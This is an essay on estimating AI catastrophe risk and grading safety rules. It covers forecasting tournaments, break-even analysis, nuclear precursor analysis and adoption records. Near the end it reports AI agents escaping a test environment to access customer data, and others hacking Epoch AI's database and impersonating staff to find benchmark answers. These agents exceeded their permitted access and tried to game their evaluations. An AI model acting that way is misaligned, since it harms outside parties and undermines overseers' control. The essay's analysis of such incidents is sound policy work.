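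The most convincing evidence that a fix prevented harm would come from running the unfixed version. In 1999, a bank could have kept an isolated, unrepaired copy of its payroll system and shown customers what it did at midnight on December 31. A developer that has corrected a fault in a model could likewise run the old version in a sealed test and let outsiders watch. This would work for faults that show up quickly, but not for a model that behaves well until it has a real chance to do harm. The events of July also showed that the test would have to be properly sealed.

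## Whether AI risk can be estimated well enough to grade a rule

The 2% and 1% in the example rule were assumptions. A real legislature needs a source for such figures, and some researchers think nobody can provide them for AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, make the fullest case for this view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They mainly discuss forecasts of human extinction. They argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic by counting similar past events, reasoning from a reliable model, or pointing to a good record of earlier forecasts, and that none of these works for AI.

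### No past cases and no theory

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by about 20%. For extinction by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these helps to predict whether someone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low figure, but that figure would cover only current technology, and people are worried about later systems.

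Scientists have a good model of the risk that an asteroid will cause a global famine, even though nobody has seen this happen. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. The unknowns in AI risk are about technical progress and politics, and nobody has a comparable model of those.

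That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting, ran in late 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters", who have excellent records in earlier tournaments, spent months trying to change one another's minds. They gave these chances that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

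| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others.

Narayanan and Kapoor think a track record can't show which forecaster to believe about very unlikely events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take around a hundred million questions to be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better score.

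This exaggerates the difficulty. The number is so large mostly because the forecasters answer different questions, so luck on ordinary questions obscures their one disagreement. If they answered the same questions, and someone used the same scoring rule but scored only the questions the second forecaster had put at 1%, a little over 1,000 of those questions would be enough. A tournament with many questions about unlikely events could therefore identify people who exaggerate small risks. It couldn't show that skill on those questions carries over to forecasting extinction by AI, and on this point Narayanan and Kapoor's argument seems right.

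They also suspect that published estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They deliberately don't consider reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom bears the burden of proof.

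Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A commenter on their essay asked whether policies shouldn't also do some good if the risk is high, and pointed out that uncertainty means the risk could be high as well as low. Narayanan and Kapoor's own case against restricting AI development relies partly on an estimate of AI risk, namely that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction.

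Their argument is weaker for smaller catastrophes, because accidents big enough to count as catastrophes under the state AI laws have happened in many industries. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes an earlier report in which Jackson and David Frelinger used cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters to construct plausible AI incidents costing millions to billions of dollars. The attack on Hugging Face also provided evidence that wasn't available in 2024. An estimate for a $1 billion AI accident could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but it would have some basis in experience.

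Another commenter on the essay argued that AI has no equivalent of the baseline climate scientists can describe, a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions. Companies have to make their AI systems controllable in order to sell them, so nobody can describe AI development without safety work. But the baseline for grading a rule is a world without that rule, which includes the safety work companies would have done anyway. Someone still has to estimate how much they would have done.

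### Should rules wait for evidence of harm?

Some people would avoid speculative estimates by regulating only after there is evidence of harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several examples. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on the most advanced models, saying that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from such models. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, wants no new kinds of regulation until we understand what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, including Narayanan, take a milder position and ask for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policies.

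This caution is reasonable because people can imagine many AI dangers, and a rule against the wrong one can be expensive without protecting anyone.

Casper and colleagues reply that waiting for evidence can prevent anyone from getting it, because companies hold much of it and have little reason to release it. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the decisions that had caused it. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down dangers that a plaintiff could later quote, the problem Viscusi's mock jurors illustrated. Some harms are hard to measure even when companies cooperate. A good safety record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times before it exploded.

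Casper and colleagues also compare some calls for evidence to the tobacco industry's demands for more proof that smoking was harmful. They point out that Bommasani's article didn't disclose five authors' ties to AI companies. Readers should know that, but it doesn't make the article's argument wrong.

Their solution depends on distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, such as a ban on releasing certain models, but it is a reason to adopt process rules that would produce better evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 of these process rules, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count, the United States had fully adopted only one,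 a government institute for AI safety, by February 2025. California has since required incident reports, and Illinois has required audits.

The ex ante standard can credit a rule for producing evidence even if the rule prevents no harm directly. Of the two honest panels described earlier, one put the yearly chance of a $1 billion catastrophe at 2% and the other at 0.02%. A rule that halves the risk for $6 million a year yields a net gain of $4 million a year if the first panel is right and a net loss of $5.9 million if the second is. A legislature that trusts both panels equally should reject the rule, because it would lose nearly $1 million a year on average. If the legislature could find out which panel was right, it would adopt the rule only in the first case and gain $2 million a year on average. A reporting requirement that would settle the question is therefore worth up to $2 million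 a year.

A reporting requirement is useless, however, if no report could change what anyone does. The X-ray in Baron and Hershey's experiments was useless for the same reason. Casper and colleagues call the downside of making a few extra companies register their models "practically negligible". That seems fair, but yearly outside audits cost more, and the evidence they produce may be of little help in assessing the largest dangers.

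Critics also worry that reporting requirements will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators that stricter rules were needed. That is a bit optimistic, given how legislators react to vivid incidents, but withholding information from them is not a good solution.

The two sides are now fairly close. In 2025 Bommasani's group, by then larger, argued in *Science* that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it.

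### A forecast with and without safeguards

Research on biological weapons has come closest to producing the estimates needed to grade a rule by the risk it reduced when adopted. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people (*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 2025). They then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios in which language models had reached particular levels of skill, and for some scenarios with safeguards.

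| What the experts assumed | Median chance of an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on genetic material | 0.4% |

In the last scenario, developers keep the most advanced models on their own servers and protect them against "jailbreaks", tricks for getting a model to ignore its restrictions. Major economies also require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. The last two rows give the kind of figures a grade needs. The baseline risk is 1.25% and the risk with the rules in force is 0.4%, so the rules reduce risk by 0.85 percentage points.

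A legislature couldn't simply use that figure, because it applies only if AI enables half of non-experts to produce influenza. If that had a 10% chance of happening by 2028, the scenario would contribute 0.085 points to the expected reduction. The experts also judged the safeguards together, so the 0.85 points can't be divided between the rule for AI developers and the rule for companies selling genetic material. And they assumed the measures were in place, whereas a real rule would face evasion and delay.

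Another weakness is that the institute recruited some of the experts from workshops and think tanks concerned with AI and biosecurity, where people are probably more worried than most biologists. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers about the effect of AI skills, which is mildly reassuring.

Most participants thought that AI wouldn't match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The experts had estimated that the yearly risk would be about 1.5% once this happened. Yet when the institute later surveyed another group, their median estimate for a similar disaster in 2028 was still 0.3%. The groups and questions differed, so the estimates don't necessarily contradict each other. But forecasters who say that a test result would multiply the risk by five may not think so once it arrives, perhaps because they have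 realised that the test matters less than they had assumed.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the later survey, which also compared forecasts with the results of an experiment. A nonprofit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use language models from the summer of 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Before the results came in, 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists predicted how many novices would complete all three main tasks.

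| | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and language models | 27% | 5.2% |

About five people in the first group and four in the second succeeded, too few to rule out a modest benefit from the models. Still, a success rate of 27% would have meant about 20 people. Superforecasters came closest, with a median forecast of 16% for the group with language models, while the virologists' median was 40%.

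Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a written virology test and overestimated how much it would help a beginner in a laboratory. A legislature can't correct for such errors by assuming that experts are always too alarmed or always too calm. The laboratory trial also provides little evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

The 77 forecasters disagreed widely about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. A quarter of them put it at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Those who had predicted the trial most accurately had a slightly lower median estimate (0.18%), but they disagreed nearly as much.

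After seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts, the 65 respondents who answered again gave a median estimate of 0.2%, and their range was much narrower. Parry and colleagues see this as growing consensus. It could also be conformity, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is more likely when there is little evidence.

GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a simple model, based on historical cases and expert estimates, to predict what would happen if AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped them plan attacks. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. GovAI's web page for the report gives an increase from 0.1% to 0.6% and about 10,000 deaths. These figures are of the same order as the institute's, but they depend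 partly on the judgement of similar experts, so they don't independently confirm it.

### Break-even analysis

When people can't agree on a probability, asking a different question can help. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts that expert judgement may be the best evidence available, but argues that analysts can ask experts for more than probabilities.

Break-even analysis calculates how much a rule must reduce risk for its benefits to equal its costs. That reduction is the rule's yearly cost divided by the loss from a catastrophe. If a rule costs $2 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the rule must cut the yearly risk by 0.2 percentage points. The legislature then needs to decide only whether the rule reduces the risk by at least that much. White House guidance on regulation has recommended this method since 2003 for benefits that agencies can't measure.

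The survey of 77 forecasters shows how much this helps. The last three columns show whether a rule that halves the yearly risk of a $1 trillion outbreak would be worth its cost at the lower quartile, the median and the upper quartile of the forecasts. Halving the risk would be very ambitious for an AI rule, because the forecasts also cover outbreaks unrelated to AI.

| Yearly cost of the rule | Required reduction, in percentage points | If the baseline is 0.005% | If it is 0.3% | If it is 1% |
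|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.001 | Worth it | Worth it | Worth it |
| $500 million | 0.05 | Not worth it | Worth it | Worth it |
| $2 billion | 0.2 | Not worth it | Not worth it | Worth it |
| $10 billion | 1 | Not worth it | Not worth it | Not worth it |

The forecasters' disagreement matters a great deal for the two rules with intermediate costs, but it makes no difference to the cheapest or the most expensive rule, at least within this range.

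Break-even analysis also applies to people who refuse to estimate the risk. Someone who rejects the $2 billion rule as not worth the money implies that it would cut the risk by less than 0.2 points. They may be right, but like the rule's supporters, they have made a judgement about the probability of a catastrophe.

Whether a rule passes depends heavily on the size of the loss it is meant to prevent. If an outbreak would cost $16 trillion, a common estimate of what COVID-19 cost the United States, the $2 billion rule would need to cut the risk by only 0.0125 percentage points. Counting all the people who might live in the distant future can make the loss from extinction so large that almost any rule passes. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. Sponsors should therefore have to defend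 their estimate of the loss as carefully as their estimate of the probability.

The cost can be just as contentious. It should include what people lose when useful AI products arrive late or not at all, which is much harder to estimate than the cost of paperwork. A legislature that shares HSE's bias towards safety and is willing to spend $3 to prevent $1 of expected harm can divide the required risk reduction by three.

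### What the sums say about AI

The economist Charles Jones applies similar reasoning to spending on AI safety in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). As Klement explains in *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, Jones starts from the value American agencies place on preventing one death, about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's yearly output per person. Spread over ten years, it is $10,000 a year. In most of the cases Jones models, it is best to spend at least 1% of national output each year on reducing the risk, even if benefits to future generations are ignored.

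Two things could make that figure too high. The $10 million comes mostly from studies of much smaller risks, often around one in 10,000, and people can't pay 100 times as much to avoid a risk 100 times as large if they don't have the money. More seriously, the benefit depends on how much risk the spending removes, and Jones has to assume that relationship because nobody has measured it.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, consider a package of US government measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate that over ten years it would cost less than $400 billion and cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth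 $1.27 trillion. Discounting the benefit by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, so the package passes a cost-benefit test. It would break even with a reduction of about 0.06 points.

The weak point is the estimate that the package would reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and say that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar but don't have room to defend it fully. For the overall risk, they rely on published estimates, including the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject Ord's estimate.

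Much of the package has little to do with AI, but Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion of it for AI safety research and governance. By their method, that spending would be justified if it had about a one in 65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe over the decade. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% by 2100 is about 0.05% a decade, so the $10 billion would have to remove only about 3% of that risk. The spending is therefore easy to justify on a fairly sceptical estimate. But if the true risk were one in a million, even eliminating it would not justify the spending.

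Shulman and Thornley also give a calculation that doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have happened about once a century, or 1% a year, and COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. Spending $32 billion a year on prevention is worthwhile if it cuts the yearly chance by 0.2 percentage points, a fifth of the risk. This calculation is more convincing than the one for global catastrophes, but it still rests on little data. One pandemic in a century is compatible with a true yearly chance from about 0.03% to 5.6%, also roughly a 200-fold range. Governments prepare for pandemics anyway, so uncertainty of this size can't by itself be a reason to do nothing about AI.

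RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, has also used break-even analysis. Its *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (2026) applies the method to government research spending. According to a summary on Society Speaks (2026), it examines whether such an investment could be justified under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. RAND similarly says that the 2025 report by Jackson and Frelinger examines what must be true for measures against AI risks to justify their costs.

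Research spending is easier to assess this way than a safety rule, because its cost is set in a budget and nobody has to delay a product. Research can also be useful whether the risk turns out to be high or low.

Jackson's 2026 paper suggests another way to make the calculations less speculative. He expects AI incidents well short of a catastrophe to become a normal part of life, with total costs that could be very large. If a $2 billion rule also prevented 20 accidents a year costing $100 million each, it would pay for itself without preventing any catastrophe. Unlike catastrophes, accidents on that scale could become frequent enough to count.

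### How accurate were past estimates?

In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), the economists Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared official cost estimates with actual costs for 28 earlier regulations, mostly about the environment and workplace safety. The estimated total cost was too high for 14 of them and too low for only three.

It may still be unsafe for regulators to mark down the costs that an industry predicts. For ordinary rules, the cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a tonne of pollution, was often about right, and agencies underestimated it about as often as they overestimated it. Total costs came out lower largely because the rules did less than the agencies had expected. Some companies didn't comply, and sometimes there was less pollution to remove than the agency had thought. In those cases the benefits were probably lower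 than predicted too. But Harrington and his colleagues found that unit costs were consistently lower than predicted for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, often because companies had found cheaper methods.

A legislature could easily make the same two errors with an AI rule: overestimating how dangerous AI would have been without the rule, or how many developers would follow it. These errors directly affect the estimated risk reduction, and they would be harder to discover than errors about pollution, which inspectors can measure.

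Errors in cost matter less than the 200-fold disagreement about the baseline. If the $2 billion rule turned out to cost $1 billion, the required reduction would fall only from 0.2 to 0.1 points.

### Which judgements survive

A cheap rule can be graded reliably even when estimates of the risk are poor. A rule that costs $10 million a year and halves the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe is worth having if the risk without it is above 0.002% a year. Requirements to report incidents or protect whistleblowers may well be cheap enough to grade this way, and the evidence they produce is a further benefit. An expensive rule can also be reliably judged not worth its cost if it would have to remove more risk than even worried experts think there is.

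A legislature can often compare two rules without knowing the baseline risk. If one rule removes half of a danger and another removes a quarter of the same danger at the same cost, the first is better whether the yearly risk is 2% or 0.02%. The legislature would still need some evidence about how well each rule works. If the rules require different kinds of audit, it could get that evidence by planting known faults in test models and seeing which audit finds more.

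RAND ran a Delphi study with 24 American experts to identify the most promising ways to make an AI catastrophe less likely (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*). In a Delphi study, people usually answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Experts who disagree about the size of the danger could still agree on which measures would reduce it most, though they might share the same mistakes.

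Comparisons across different dangers are much less reliable. Judging whether $2 billion would do more good preventing AI-assisted outbreaks or preventing agents from escaping requires a baseline estimate of each risk, and either estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100. Small differences between estimates don't mean much either. If one panel estimates that a rule would lower the yearly risk to 1% and another estimates 1.2%, the difference is not a good reason to prefer one set of officials to another.

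The hardest rules to grade are expensive ones that are worth adopting only if the danger is fairly large, such as licensing or limits on how fast capabilities grow. An analyst can say how high the risk must be for such a rule to be sound, but can't honestly call it sound outright. For example, a rule that costs $2 billion a year and halves the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe is worth adopting if the annual risk without the rule is above 0.4%. Supporters and opponents should both be able to accept that calculation, and they can then argue about whether the risk is that high.

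## What an adoption record must contain and how to check it

An adoption record is the dated file of risk estimates, evidence, costs and dissent that officials compile when they adopt a rule. If the record contained only one figure, such as a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, almost nothing short of a catastrophe could count as evidence against that figure. The record is much more useful if it breaks the figure into the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, because people can test or count some of those steps every year.

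### Breaking the risk into steps

Suppose the 2% baseline risk comes from criminals or AI agents trying to cause mass harm. Officials estimate a 20% chance of a serious attempt in any year, a 50% chance that the developer's safeguards fail to stop it, and a 20% chance that the attempt ends in catastrophe if it gets past the safeguards. Multiplying the three gives 2%.

The rule requires stronger safeguards, which officials expect to fail only 25% of the time. If every developer complies, the yearly risk is 20% × 25% × 20%, or 1%. If developers who comply make only 80% of the models that attackers try to use, the risk is 1% for those models and 2% for the rest, which averages 1.2%. The rule would then be expected to reduce the risk by 0.8 percentage points instead of one.

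That calculation assumes that attackers don't seek out the weakest developer. If half of all serious attempts involve models from the developers who ignore the rule, the risk is 1.5%, and if all of them do, the rule doesn't reduce the risk. So the record should list which developers officials expect to comply, as well as how many.

Small errors can also multiply. If the first and third estimates could each be anywhere from 10% to 40%, and the second from 30% to 70%, the yearly risk could be as low as 0.3% or as high as 11.2%. All three are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction unless they share a mistake, such as basing the last step on typical attackers when anyone who can beat the safeguards is probably more capable than most.

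Engineers in several British industries already write a similar argument, called a safety case, to explain why a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how AI developers could write one, and how they could also give each step a probability and combine these into an overall risk. An adoption record is about a rule rather than one company's system, but much of the evidence would be the same.

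### What belongs in the record

- The harm, and how it would happen. If the record mentions only "an AI catastrophe", nobody can later say whether a particular disaster was the kind the rule was supposed to prevent.
- The baseline risk, with a range. Sponsors can't then raise the baseline after a catastrophe to make the rule look better, and critics can't lower it after some quiet years.
- The rule's effect on each step. A rule that halves safeguard failure and a rule that halves the number of attempts reduce the risk equally, but it takes different evidence to check them.
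- Expected compliance. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson found that past regulations often did less than agencies had predicted, partly because some companies didn't comply.
- Costs, including risks that the rule moves elsewhere. Stricter safeguards on commercial models could push criminals towards freely downloadable models with weaker ones. Attempts on the commercial models would fall, but the danger to the public might not.
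- The evidence, and the strongest dissent. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators read a "risk case" alongside each safety case, which would in effect put the AI system on trial. For a rule, opponents should write the opposing case and give their own estimates, so that they can't pick a convenient rival figure later either.
- The observations that would raise or lower the estimate. For example, officials could commit to raising the 25% figure if safeguards fail in more than 40% of the first year's tests.

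Officials would probably most like to leave out the last item, since it shows their opponents exactly what to look for. But without it, each side can wait to see a test result before deciding what it means.

### Tests, audits and forecasts

Safeguard failure is the easiest of the three steps to check. Suppose independent testers make 20 serious attempts to get past compliant developers' safeguards, and five succeed. That result is about 14 times as likely if the true failure rate is 25% as if it is still 50%. We would need about 258 years without a catastrophe to get equally strong evidence.

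The 20 attempts need to be fairly independent. If the same trick succeeded all five times, the testers have found only one weakness, and their estimate is less reliable than it would be if the attempts were independent. They should also attack the models of developers who don't comply, to check the 50% figure. They need to repeat the tests often, since a result from January may be a poor guide to a model released in June.

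Auditors can check compliance by examining a sample of model releases. If 40 out of 50 comply, the true rate is probably between 67% and 89%. If attackers choose models at random, that puts the yearly risk between 1.1% and 1.3%, which is precise enough for most purposes. A regulator could audit every company that builds the most advanced models, because there are so few. The larger worry is that a developer will comply only while auditors are watching.

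Estimates of serious attempts are harder to check because such attempts are infrequent. Even if the 20% estimate is right, there is an 11% chance of seeing none in ten years. But officials can also forecast related events that happen more often, and independent scorers can grade those forecasts with the Brier score, the measure used in the forecasting tournament described earlier. For a yes-or-no question, the scorer squares the probability the forecast gave to the wrong answer and doubles the result. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5.

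| Forecast for the rule's first year | Probability | Did it happen? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers publish a way past a complying developer's safeguards | 80% | Yes | 0.08 |
| A developer misses a reporting deadline | 30% | No | 0.18 |
| An AI agent breaks into another company's systems | 10% | Yes | 1.62 |

The average is 0.63, which is worse than answering 50% every time. It would be unfair to dismiss the officials for that, because events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, and three forecasts are too few to distinguish bad judgement from bad luck. With 50 forecasts of 20%, we could also check the officials' calibration, meaning whether events happen as often as their probabilities imply. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about ten events should happen, though luck would typically move the total by about three. If 20 happened, the officials would almost certainly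 have been underestimating the danger.

The Brier score is nearly useless for judging forecasts of the catastrophe. After a year without one, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0002 and a forecast of 2% scores 0.0008. Officials' good scores on short-term questions are a reason to trust their judgement on similar questions, but less of a reason to trust their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. In the survey on biological risk, the people who had best predicted the result of a laboratory trial still disagreed widely about the chance of a deadly epidemic.

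### How nuclear regulators measure near misses

The hardest step to check is the chance that an attempt ends in catastrophe once it gets past the safeguards, and near misses are the best evidence about it. Nuclear regulators face a similar problem in estimating the chance of core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats. In 1978 an expert committee urged the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to make more use of plants' operating records in estimating risk. The NRC set up its accident sequence precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, and released the first major report in 1982, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

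The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. Plants must report events such as a failure of safety equipment, and a national laboratory screens out about 85% of these reports. For an event that needs detailed analysis, an analyst changes a computer model of that plant to match what went wrong, then calculates how likely core damage was, given those failures. An event counts as a precursor if that probability is at least about one in a million. If it is at least one in 1,000, the event is a "significant" precursor, and the NRC reports it to Congress.

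In a simplified example, a storm cuts off a nuclear plant's outside power, and one of its two emergency generators fails. If the other generator fails 5% of the time, and the crew can't restore power soon enough in 4% of those cases, the chance of core damage is 5% × 4%, or 0.2%. The analyst gets this answer even though the second generator started and the core wasn't damaged, which avoids the usual mistake of judging a near miss by its harmless outcome.

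The NRC assigned the same figure, 0.2%, to a real event in 1996 at the Catawba 2 reactor in South Carolina. Transformer faults had cut off outside power, and operators needed almost two and a half hours to connect one of the emergency generators.

Some near misses come much closer to disaster than others. In 2002 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had cracked nozzles, a damaged reactor vessel head and other faults, and the NRC put the chance of core damage at six in 1,000. When the South Texas 1 reactor lost outside power in 2024, the chance was four in a million. A simple tally would count each as one incident, although core damage was 1,500 times as likely in the first. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, two of which account for about 65% of the total risk.

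Hunter also finds no significant increase in precursors over the decade and takes this as a sign that the industry's risk management and the NRC's oversight are effective. The data don't establish this, because the plants might have been equally safe with less oversight, and a test based on 74 events could miss a moderate increase.

### What it would take to do this for AI

In the three-step example, an attempt that the safeguards stopped had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe without the rule (50% × 20%), or 5% with it. An attempt that got past the safeguards and then failed had a 20% chance. With five such attempts, we should have expected about one catastrophe, so counting them as five successes would be a mistake.

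These probabilities are made up, and nobody knows the real ones for AI incidents. In the July attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and accessed five customer datasets, but the platform found no effect on other customer-facing models or applications, Xinhua reports. METR's investigation suggests that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored, so their aims may have limited the damage more than any barrier did. An analyst would then need the probability that agents with the same access would pursue a more harmful goal, which tables of failure rates don't include.

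A regulator would also need to know how an AI incident can become a catastrophe. Nuclear engineers have spent decades working out how accidents lead to core damage, while AI researchers are still discovering what their models can do. The regulator would also need to know how often each safeguard fails and whether several can fail for the same reason. If a developer uses one copy of a model to monitor another, an attack that works on one may work on both, so multiplying their failure rates would make the system look much safer than it is.

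The nuclear programme excludes reports related to security. It covers broken equipment, bad weather and human error, none of which is a deliberate attempt to exploit a plant's weakest point. Criminals look for weak points, and AI agents can too, so past failure rates would be a worse guide to the reliability of AI safeguards than to that of diesel generators. AI models also change within months, before anyone can collect much data on them.

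Finally, a regulator needs to hear about incidents that ended harmlessly and to know how many tests developers ran. If California is right that OpenAI did not disclose some incidents, developers don't publish all of this voluntarily.

Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, is more hopeful about voluntary reports. He describes how, in October 2026, Trajectory Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, for benchmark answers that didn't exist, tried to break into its database and impersonated its staff. When the testers redirected them to a local copy of the site, the agents recognised it as a copy and twice went back to the real one. Both organisations published reports in November, and Epoch proposed that testers get consent beforehand, monitor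 tests actively and report fully afterwards.

Neely thinks they stayed honest because they were certain the other side would publish. This is plausible, but that expectation exists only when an incident affects an outsider who notices it. If an agent escapes its test environment but never leaves the developer's own network, there is no outside party to publish an account. Only a legal duty to report is likely to reveal many of those incidents.

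Full precursor analysis is therefore not currently possible for AI, but a regulator could start by recording how many independent safeguards were left when each incident stopped. This would at least distinguish an agent stopped by the last working safeguard from one stopped by the first of five.

### Assessors who don't know the result

Even with a good record, people who know that a catastrophe followed may grade the decision too harshly. Blind review would avoid this, because assessors would grade the decision from the record as it stood on the day of adoption, without learning what happened next. The organisers should mix in records of other rules, some followed by disasters and some not, because assessors who receive only one record may guess that something went wrong.

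Scientific journals already do something similar with "registered reports". Referees judge a study's question and methods before the researchers have any results, and the journal then agrees to publish the study whatever the results are. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that 44% of registered reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Researchers may choose hypotheses that are less likely to be true for registered reports, but a gap that large suggests knowing the results strongly affects which other studies get written up and published.

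No government appears to have published a blind review of a safety rule, so we don't know how well one would work in practice.

After a major AI catastrophe, it would be hard to find a qualified assessor who hadn't heard about it. The simplest solution is for an independent panel to grade the record and publish the grade within a few months of adoption, when nobody knows the result. The original grade would stand even if later tests and incidents changed the estimates or gave good reasons to amend or repeal the rule.

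### What current laws make people write down

Existing AI laws require developers to document quite a lot, but they don't require legislators to document how much they expect the law to reduce risk. SB 53, for example, begins with a list of findings that mentions AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but gives no probability for any of them and no estimate of the law's effect.

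California's SB 53, reproduced in the online AI policy archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. California State Assembly staff noted in a bill analysis that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A developer can therefore comply without stating any probabilities.

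New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and she signed the amendments in March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that most of them bring the act closer to California's law. One useful addition, in the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires a state office to publish a yearly report, starting in 2028, that recommends any changes the law needs. The office could choose to include estimates of the law's effect.

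The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to what an adoption record needs. Signing it is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models who sign its safety chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk and to justify why the remaining risk is acceptable. They also agree to describe the conditions that would invalidate this justification.

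| What the record should contain | What California and New York make developers write | What the EU code asks developers to write |
|---|---|---|
| The harm and its pathway | Summaries of their assessments, using the law's definition of catastrophic risk | Scenarios for each major risk |
| Baseline risk, with a range | Nothing specific | An estimate of probability and severity, which can be in words |
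| Effect on each step | A description of safeguards | A justification that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Expected compliance with the rule | Nothing | Nothing |
| Costs and displaced risks | Nothing | Nothing |
| Evidence and dissent | How far outside evaluators took part | Outside evaluators' reports, if there are any |
| What would change the estimate | Criteria for updating the framework | Conditions that would undermine the justification |

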